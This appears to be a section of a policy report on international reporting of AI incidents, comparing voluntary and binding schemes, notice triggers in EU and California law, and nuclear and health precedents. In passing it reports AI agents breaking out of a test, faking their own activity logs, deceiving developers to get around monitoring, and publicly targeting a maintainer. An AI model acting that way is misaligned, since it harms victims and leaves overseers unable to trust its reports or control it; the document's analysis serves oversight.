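MacCarthy and Schonander have the narrowest aims. Specialists from the American and Chinese governments would meet often to compare how they test models and keep them under control. An initial list of risks might include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source developers would stay off the agenda. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. The proposal follows the example of the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither treated that as a concession.

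MacCarthy and Schonander mention incidents only in passing, suggesting that the plan "perhaps" include a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something extraordinary or urgent happens. They published on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and the two governments have since gone further by agreeing to set up a US–China AI channel. Wong would run a trial and then consider rules, but MacCarthy and Schonander would keep rule-making out of the exchange for good. They think red lines might enter the talks once trust has grown, but the parties "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms", and any worldwide forum that grows out of the exchange should stay strictly non-regulatory.

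The Manchester Compact is so far a statement of intent. It covers disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators will have to decide whether companies or governments should disclose the risks and incidents. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach countries that the Singapore pilot may not, though both countries could also weaken it.

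Some governments and companies have already signed something similar. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, stresses the urgency of "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management". Six governments and ten companies had signed on that day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, but not the American or Chinese governments. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the participants pledged to share warnings about serious incidents.

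### No single agency in Washington or Beijing

Even a voluntary exchange needs someone at each end who can understand a warning and act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has one agency that can do this for advanced AI. An American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models, focused on cyberattacks. But the process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it.

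China has a different version of the problem. Asia Society lists nine bodies with a stake in AI safety, including the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, and the army, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. China may also choose negotiators more for their personal contacts than for their expertise. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, suggests that the finance ministry might help lead China's delegation because one of its vice ministers reportedly helped arrange the talks with the US Treasury, even though the ministry has little to do with AI policy.

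Suppose the two countries had agreed last summer to a duty to notify, and American agents had then entered a Chinese ministry's network. A US official would have had to find out which of the nine bodies could read the technical details and which could order the ministry to disconnect its servers. Several of them, or none, might have claimed the case. Supporters of voluntary sharing can fairly argue that a duty does little good until each side knows whom to call, and that low-stakes exchanges between experts are an easy way to find out.

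But the same facts can support a treaty. The nuclear and health agreements both obliged governments to name a contact point, and a treaty deadline for naming one can end a quarrel between agencies that would otherwise last years. Giving that office engineers and the authority to judge a risk takes longer than naming it. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a layered arrangement, with technical channels between experts under political oversight. That would be more than MacCarthy and Schonander want but less than a treaty.

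### Easy reports and costly ones

Advocates of binding duties reply that voluntary schemes miss the incidents companies have most reason to hide. A company loses little by describing a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund. If its agents have broken into a foreign government's network, a report may bring lawsuits, fines and a ban on its products, and under a voluntary scheme nobody can make it report. The events that other countries most need to hear about are therefore the least likely to be reported, and the resulting database could make AI look safer than it is.

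The record since the summer gives this reply some support. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In October, governments used a closed-door meeting at a cybersecurity conference to ask Anthropic and OpenAI for faster and more open reporting of AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. The request suggests that they were not satisfied with what the companies volunteered. One of The Future Society's main findings is that it is difficult to give anyone a good reason to disclose an incident. The nuclear guidelines of 1985 did not lead the Soviet Union to warn anyone about Chernobyl.

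Companies do sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts. Hugging Face published its own security failure within days of detecting it. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions, and disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to AsiaOne. But OpenAI did so two months after a scandal, and it chose which cases to include. Supporters can also cite the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima process. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under it, the OECD's secretary-general said at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). This shows that some organisations are willing to report, but their reports mostly describe how they manage risk in general, which is much easier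 to publish than an account of a particular accident.

Wong's comparison with aviation supports both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Pilots in many countries report their own near misses through voluntary, confidential schemes, and safety officials have learned a great deal from these reports. But these schemes supplement mandatory reporting. Under international aviation rules, a country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries where it was registered and built.

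Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a similar combination for AI within a country, with one system collecting mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from ordinary citizens. They would model the other two kinds on what mandatory reports must contain, so that officials can compare them. Between countries, the same approach could require reports of only the gravest events and leave the rest to voluntary exchange. Governments would then have to settle definitions only for the few kinds of AI incident they already agree they would want to hear about.

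Neither side has tested its claim on AI incidents between countries, because no scheme of either kind has run for long enough. The organisers of Singapore's pilot could gather some evidence. Whenever a serious incident came out through the press, a lawsuit or a victim, they could check whether a participant had known about it and not reported it. A year or two of such checks would give a rough idea of how many damaging reports participants withhold, provided that they agreed at the start to answer the question.

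## What should set off a notice

Any arrangement for sharing warnings about AI, voluntary or binding, must specify what triggers a notice. Proposed triggers differ in how long they would have a government wait before telling anyone.

Some proposals call for a notice only after confirmed harm. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a plan for voluntary notices between the two governments, sets its thresholds at death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. A notice would follow within 48 hours. These thresholds produce few false alarms, and officials can check them against hospital records or invoices, but the warning comes only after the damage.

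The nuclear treaty requires notice earlier, when an accident is likely to have effects across a border, but the government that had the accident judges whether that is likely. A third approach is a list of events that always require notice. The Health Regulations combine such a list with open questions, to catch events nobody thought to list.

### Triggers and deadlines now in force

The AI rules in this table bind or guide companies, which report to a regulator. The three older agreements are between governments.

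| Rule | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | A planned danger to ships or aircraft; a collision or other incident | Usually three to five days ahead; none after an incident | No |
| Early Notification Convention | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" | No |
| Health Regulations | One case of a disease on the always-notify list, or two yeses on the decision chart | 24 hours after assessment | One case can be enough |
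| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Almost always |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | Almost always |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the event | Not for a breach, on its wording |
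| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, in three categories out of four |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
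- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report an incident as soon as they establish a link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table gives the maximum number of days, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete.

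The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office, but the Act sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, does. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The Code expressly counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether this can oblige anyone to report a theft that has harmed nobody, because the Code is meant to explain the Act and the Act's definition requires harm.

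California's law is narrower. It applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
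3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious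 injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Deadlines vary even more elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, counting the EU as one. It found 27 provisions that require or recommend reports of serious AI incidents, but only six set a period in hours or days. Two Indian guidelines on cyber incidents allow six hours, and a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI allows 72. The other three are European, and the longest of them allows 15 days for a first report, sixty times the shortest period. Most of the remaining provisions use words such as "promptly" or leave the period to a future rule.

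Eight of the twenty countries, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty. Among the twenty, only EU law currently requires AI model makers to report incidents. An international deadline of a day or two would have little effect in the other countries, because their governments might never receive the first report.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out whether triggers of this kind would catch real events. They started with 27 features that other reporting systems use to sort incidents, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an official works through in order:

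1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is that judgement?
2. Does existing law exclude the incident, for instance because it is military?
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the system? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
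5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and does that harm reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. For each of ten incidents, the team asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

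| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
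| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospital stays and deaths | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user with violent chats who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
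| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-made fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |

The team excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. It excluded the school shooting because AI might have helped detect the attacker but did not cause the attack. It left out the targeting systems under a military exclusion that it took from existing law without endorsing. That exclusion would leave a serious gap in a reporting channel between rival countries, where advocates worry most about a malfunctioning drone.

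The study is weak evidence that these eight criteria would work in practice. It covers only ten incidents, and the team that wrote the criteria also applied them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers, and some of their own are debatable. They judged that the Chinese spying campaign should be escalated immediately, although hackers who direct an AI tool do not obviously fit any of the three events in step 3. The Grok images and the psychological harm reached only level 3 in any single category when the team used a numerical scale, yet the team escalated both after assessing many small harms together. The study is more persuasive about existing laws, in which it finds four design features that hide incidents.

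A rule that requires notice only after confirmed harm could let the theft of a model go unreported. A company may discover that a thief has copied its model without ever learning what the thief did with it.

Judging each incident alone can miss cumulative harm, since one fake image may do moderate harm but millions do far more. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident, but the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms require them to add up related incidents with the same root cause.

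Some legal thresholds are hard to test. For example, an engineer cannot easily tell whether a malfunction has breached EU obligations on fundamental rights. California's thresholds are clear but very high. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would meet neither the casualty threshold nor the damage threshold. The EU's financial rules use thresholds that are also clear but lower, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000.

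**Treating a continuing harm as an event.** A reporting form asks when the incident happened, and some harms have no date.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues would require a danger to be reported before it causes harm only when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Stolen model weights are the clearest example, because the thief may use the model a year later on another continent, where the authorities may not know which model it was.

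They found only one trigger in current law that works without confirmed harm, California's rule on models that deceive their developers. New York came close to adding more. The September 2025 version of its bill made the theft or "escape" of a model reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

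The case for reporting stolen weights early is strong, because a theft is a definite event and there are few advanced models to steal. Loss of control is harder to define. An agent that ignores an instruction for ten seconds and an agent that copies itself to a foreign server have both, in some sense, escaped control. Without a definition that separates these cases, most of the arguments would be about loss of control.

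### Harms that never become an event

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can say on which day or in which country this began. A rule based on severity and spread across borders would always be triggered, which would make it useless as an alarm. If the rule excluded these cases, one of the larger harms on the team's list would go unreported.

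Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a limit set in advance. AI developers could likewise report an unusual rise in a harm, or a change in who suffers it. They would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI counts "risk factors" and Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", which overlap only in part. They would then have to measure continuously, which they do not do now, before anyone could set a limit. Until someone else sets that limit, each company in effect decides what level of harm is normal.

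This is a sensible plan for regulators, but it has little to do with urgent notices between countries. A government that learns of a slow rise in psychological harm can wait for a quarterly report. Including such harms in the same duty as stolen weights would make the duty harder to negotiate without making anyone noticeably safer.

### Whether officials read the same rule the same way

Open questions catch events that no list foresaw, but only if officials in different countries answer them similarly. Researchers have tested this for the Health Regulations. In 2009, Haustein and colleagues asked 193 national contact points to apply the decision chart to ten invented health events, and had a panel of experts judge the same events independently. They published the results in 2011 as *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*

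About 74% of the contact points replied. For the five events that the experts considered notifiable, the median share of contact points that agreed was 82%. For the other five it was 51%, so officials were about as likely to send an unnecessary notice as to hold it back. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern in the chart's accuracy for new infections. The chart flagged 95.6% of the events that deserved a notice but ruled out only 38% of those that did not. About a third of the events it flagged deserved a notice.

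For a warning system, these errors are the safer kind, since a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary email. Edelstein and colleagues thought the false alarms acceptable as long as WHO received few notices overall. But the chart probably works less well in real outbreaks, because officials judging an invented one have all the facts and face no pressure from ministers worried about tourism.

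An AI chart would start from a worse position, because officials do not yet agree on what an incident is. Before settling the wording, negotiators could gauge the extent of this disagreement with little effort by sending ten invented AI incidents to officials in thirty countries. Gomez and colleagues suggest similar exercises with assessors from outside their own team.

### Near misses and the fear of a flood

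The sharpest practical dispute is over whether near misses should be reported. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends requiring developers to report them, and to report incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its other recommendations are independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its owner, rules on which data developers must keep, trials of a safe harbour for early and candid reports, and checks that companies fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

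GovAI bases its argument on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies. The public learned of them from researchers, victims, government testers and the developers' own announcements. Several places already had reporting laws, but these did not reliably bring the incidents to light. A rule that requires notice only after serious harm will miss most of what engineers could learn from, because an agent that breaks out and does little damage has the same flaw as one that does a lot.

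*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* supports near-miss reporting but warns that too low a threshold can swamp the system with reports of doubtful use. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At the top of that range, a country with ten harmful AI incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses to read about.

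AI may well produce numbers like these. In ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. Large developers run far more tests.

No country in their study has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice defines the term but largely leaves the company to decide whether to act. The company has to do so only if it has reasonable grounds to think the event seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial firms goes further and calls for a report when an incident that could threaten the financial system may occur. California has yet to decide how it will sort the incident information it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026)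 lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

Much of the dispute would be settled if companies reported near misses to their own regulator and the regulator passed on only a few. A national office can handle many reports. The American scheme for confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff has received more than two million since 1975, or about 40,000 a year. A foreign ministry's duty officer cannot handle that many, and will probably stop reading them carefully after a run of trivial ones. The last of the eight criteria is a reasonable filter, because the regulator would report a near miss abroad only if it exposed a weakness that others share.

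The filter for "minor" incidents would need careful wording, because AI companies would be tempted to use it to avoid reporting serious ones. Some American states did not require companies to tell customers about stolen data if the data was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

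### Two cases

These triggers can be tested on two cases, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and a hypothetical theft. In the hypothetical, an intruder copies the weights of an advanced American model on a Monday and the developer finds out on Friday. The developer sells its products in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not yet used the model. The three older agreements do not cover AI, so the table applies their triggers by analogy.

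| Trigger | Hugging Face incident | Stolen weights, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Not beforehand, because OpenAI believed its test was sealed off; an exchange of information afterwards | No. The developer planned nothing dangerous, and the two sides have had no encounter |
| Early Notification Convention | Yes by 20 July, and arguably as soon as agents reached the internet | Probably, and at once, because a copy can cross a border in minutes |
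| Health Regulations | Yes. The event was unusual and could spread | Yes, for the same two reasons |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No. The agents were not a high-risk product | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Unclear. Opening customers' data may have infringed their rights | Probably not, unless the theft itself counts as serious harm to property |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, by 25 July | Yes on its wording, within five days of discovery |
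| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | No, until it leads to death or injury |
| The 48-hour US–China proposal | Only if losses passed $200,000 | No. The AI system has not yet caused any damage |
| Gomez and colleagues | Yes, at once, for loss of control | Yes, at once, if step 1 lets it through |

Whether California's law, SB 53, required a notice about the Hugging Face incident is a closer question than it looks. The agents injured nobody, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which resembles the deception in the fourth category. The test was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks, so the exception for tests designed to bring out deception may not apply. The state would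 still have had to find that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable officials could disagree about that. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

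The stolen weights expose a flaw in the criteria of Gomez and colleagues. Step 1 of their flowchart is to decide whether AI was a cause of the incident. If a human thief copies a model, AI did not cause the theft. Anyone applying the flowchart literally would therefore discard the incident at that step, two steps before the list that names it. The team clearly did not intend this, and a few words would fix it, but it shows how easily a drafting error can exclude an event the rule was meant to cover.

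The nuclear and health tests cover both cases, although they weren't written for software, while the laws written for AI mostly miss them. This is because the laws and the treaties serve different purposes. California and the EU can fine a company that fails to report, so their lawmakers had reason to define the duty narrowly. The treaties exist so that other countries can protect themselves, which makes an early, uncertain notice more useful than a late, accurate one. An AI treaty that copied a domestic definition would miss the same incidents the domestic law does.

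Domestic law would limit a treaty even if the treaty had a better trigger. After the theft, the US government might have to warn other countries immediately, even though California's law did not require the developer to tell anyone. The developer might well call the FBI voluntarily. Even when the law does require a report, a company can meet California's deadline by reporting on day 15, which is too late for a prompt warning to other countries.

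Broad questions can also prompt unnecessary notices. The two answers that catch both cases, "unusual" and "able to spread", would fit many odd but harmless failures of popular software. The always-notify list catches both cases with less guesswork. This is some evidence in the list's favor, because Gomez and colleagues wrote it before the July break-in.

Even so, much would depend on when the time limit for reporting began. The rule-breaking that an OpenAI team noticed in late May was already reportable under a strict reading of "loss of control", but under a looser one it was a minor breach in a test, of the kind that engineers see often and usually just fix.

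## Whether governments give notice when it costs them

Even a well-drafted trigger works only if a government is willing to act on it, and giving notice usually has drawbacks. Trade and travel tend to suffer first. When MERS, a lung disease related to SARS, broke out in South Korea in 2015, the number of foreign visitors in midsummer fell 41% from a year earlier, according to *Infectious disease and economics*. Villarreal adds that a government that admits to an outbreak may look ineffective at home and abroad, and that one that publishes little about its own work is unlikely to be more open with foreigners. A candid notice about a military accident, or one involving an advanced AI model, may also give away secrets.

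A country that reports an incident may also receive foreign experts, vaccines or equipment sooner, and other governments are more likely to believe its next statement. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends heavily on how likely the incident is to become known anyway.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a government has just confirmed an outbreak that nobody abroad knows about. The figures are invented and could be in millions of dollars. If the government reports the outbreak, travel and trade restrictions will cost it 100 and foreign help will be worth 20, so reporting costs 80. If it keeps quiet and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If someone finds out, it suffers the same restrictions, gets no help in time and loses another 60 because other governments stop trusting it, for a total of 160. Silence costs less on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%,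 since half of 160 is 80.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of being found out | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| A treaty adds a penalty of 40 for concealment | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| Foreign help is worth 50 instead of 20 | 50 | 160 | 31% |
| Other countries halve their restrictions on those who report | 30 | 160 | 19% |

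Penalties do little when discovery is unlikely. At a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be 640, more than six times the damage from the restrictions, before a government could expect to lose less by reporting than by staying silent. Rewards do not depend on the chance of discovery. If a government received both the extra help and the halved restrictions, it would lose nothing by reporting, even if it was sure of keeping its secret.

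Real governments are less orderly than this. Ministers may care more about next month than next year, and they can delay giving notice, often with little penalty if they can later say they were still checking. But there is some evidence that governments respond to these incentives.

In 1987 an outbreak of meningitis struck the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia began requiring vaccination, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a country that reported cases could make the journey harder for its pilgrims. In 1996, after a large epidemic in Africa, WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared what 54 African countries reported before and after each change. Under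 the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year, relative to the earlier trend. Once a report could bring vaccine, about 6% more countries reported each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar shifts.

The fall was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. Nobody would have believed a country inside the belt that claimed to have no cases, so countries there had less to gain from silence.

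The evidence has limits. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the fall in reporting under the Saudi rule became smaller and only weakly significant, although the later rise remained. WHO introduced the vaccine scheme along with a standard reporting method, which may explain part of that rise. The international rules of the time did not cover meningitis, so the study is about how governments behave when they have no duty to report.

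### Three nuclear cases

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster struck Japan at 05:46 universal time on 11 March 2011. The IAEA began responding before Japan notified it. Its earthquake specialists alerted the agency's duty manager 56 minutes after the earthquake, and by 07:21 staff had reached Japan's nuclear regulator, the country's official contact point. The regulator sent its first formal message at 08:45, mentioning only a different power station, Onagawa. It named Fukushima Daiichi in a second message an hour later, about three hours after the plant's operator told Japanese officials that the plant had lost power.

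Japan could not have hidden the disaster, so the case is better evidence of how quickly governments give notice than of whether they are willing to. Much of the early information came in Japanese press releases, which the IAEA had to translate. The prime minister's office and the health ministry handled parts of the response, but neither was a contact point, and at first the agency did not receive some of what the government's emergency headquarters was telling the public. Communication improved only after the IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo on 17 March and liaison officers followed. Many governments also failed to acknowledge the first alert, and IAEA staff had to telephone them.

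Other countries imposed restrictions on Japan despite its openness. About 40 countries screened passengers, food and goods from Japan. Some checked toys and clothes, and at least one banned certain non-food goods. International agencies had found that radiation at Japanese airports and seaports posed no risk to health or transport.

Willingness to report mattered more in the autumn of 2017. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. Within days 27 other European countries had detected it, at its highest levels since Chernobyl, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). The amounts were harmless. Because the monitors found none of the other substances a damaged reactor would release, specialists suspected an accident at a plant that reprocesses spent fuel or makes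 radioactive sources.

The IAEA asked its members for their measurements. Thirty-six countries sent results. All of them, and nine others that had no monitoring equipment, denied that anything had happened on their territory. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the agency said that it could not locate the release "without factual reporting from a State of the origin". France's radiation protection institute combined 368 measurements with weather data and, without such a report, placed the source between the Volga and the Urals and the release in the last week of September.

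Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. Rosatom, the state company that runs it, said there had been no incidents at Russia's nuclear facilities. The list that the IAEA sent to governments on 13 October contained two Russian measurements, one showing no ruthenium and the other a minimal amount. Russia's weather service said it posted readings online that same day from two stations within 100 kilometres of Mayak. They were 986 and 440 times the previous month's level. Few people abroad seem to have noticed the readings until the service drew attention to them on 21 November. The service's head denied any cover-up and said the data did not reveal the source.

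Russia then invited foreign scientists to join a commission, which met in January and April 2018. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) asked whether experts could take measurements on site, but the request "did not receive a positive answer". Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French nuclear safety commissioner who attended both meetings, told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and the Russian members disagreed. In 2019 a study of 1,300 measurements again pointed to Mayak, which had been trying to extract material from unusually fresh spent fuel for a physics experiment in Italy. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that the ruthenium's composition was consistent with civilian rather than military work. Russia has never accepted responsibility.

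It is less clear that Russia broke the Early Notification Convention. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, wrote in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the origin, "as required by the 1986 convention". But the duty applies only if a release could matter for safety in another state, and no European country had to take protective measures. Russian officials could have admitted a release and argued that it fell below the threshold. Instead they denied any release, which suggests that they cared more about prestige, or the plant's reputation with customers, than about the legal question.

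In the third case the government had military secrets to protect. On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed several specialists, including five Rosatom employees. Officials first said the defence ministry had been testing a liquid-fuelled rocket engine, but two days later Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". The US State Department concluded in October that the explosion had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, as the Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation* recounts.

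When the IAEA contacted Russia's emergencies ministry, the ministry replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It added that radiation in the region was at its natural level. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, compares this reply with the convention's list of activities. The reply is weak if the missile carried a reactor, since the convention covers reactors whatever their purpose. It is stronger if the device was only a small isotope source, because the convention lists isotopes for medicine, industry and space but not for weapons.

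Outsiders also lost some of their means of checking. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reported that two Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more on 13 August. Russian officials blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. If Russia cut the data on purpose, it was reducing the chance of discovery, and a penalty for failing to notify would not have prevented that. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) commentary complained that the authorities had withheld safety information even where no military secret was at stake.

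No government clearly invoked the convention's mandatory duty in any of these three cases. The IAEA's report on Fukushima describes Japan as providing information under Article 3, which covers voluntary reports. Accidents at power reactors fall under the mandatory articles, so the reference may be a slip, or Japan may have doubted that the release would be significant for other countries. No government gave notice of the ruthenium release, and Russia said the convention did not apply to Nyonoksa. The contact points and message systems built around the convention have therefore been used more than the mandatory duty.

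### Mexico, West Africa and South Africa

Under the Health Regulations, governments have more often reported and then suffered for it. In early April 2009, local media described a strange respiratory illness in La Gloria, a town in Veracruz, Mexico. A Canadian system that scans the news passed the story to WHO on 10 April, and the next day WHO's regional office asked Mexico to verify it. Mexico replied on 12 April, a Sunday. Its contact point, Hugo López-Gatell, judged that the outbreak might be an international emergency because it was severe and unusual. Mexico sent further notices on 17 and 22 April. Laboratories in Canada and the United States identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexican samples on 23 April, and WHO declared an emergency on 25 April.

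This chronology comes from *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, López-Gatell and colleagues, 2013). López-Gatell was helping to assess his own response, but the dated messages make the account fairly easy to check. The study concludes that the world could have reacted about a week earlier at best, which would not have stopped the virus from spreading.

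Mexico got laboratory help within days. It also lost a million tourists over five months and $2.8 billion in tourism revenue, according to *Infectious disease and economics*, while *From isolation to revival* puts its trade deficit in pork products at $27 million. These figures overstate the losses caused by reporting the epidemic, because some visitors would have stayed away once it became obvious, whoever announced it, and Mexico was already in a recession.

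The West African Ebola epidemic shows that a government can report an outbreak late without having hidden it. The first patient probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, in a region where doctors did not expect Ebola. A laboratory identified the virus only in March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. A penalty for concealment would not have helped during those three months, because the government did not know it had Ebola. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites a travel industry report that tourism later fell across Africa, so countries with no cases lost visitors too.

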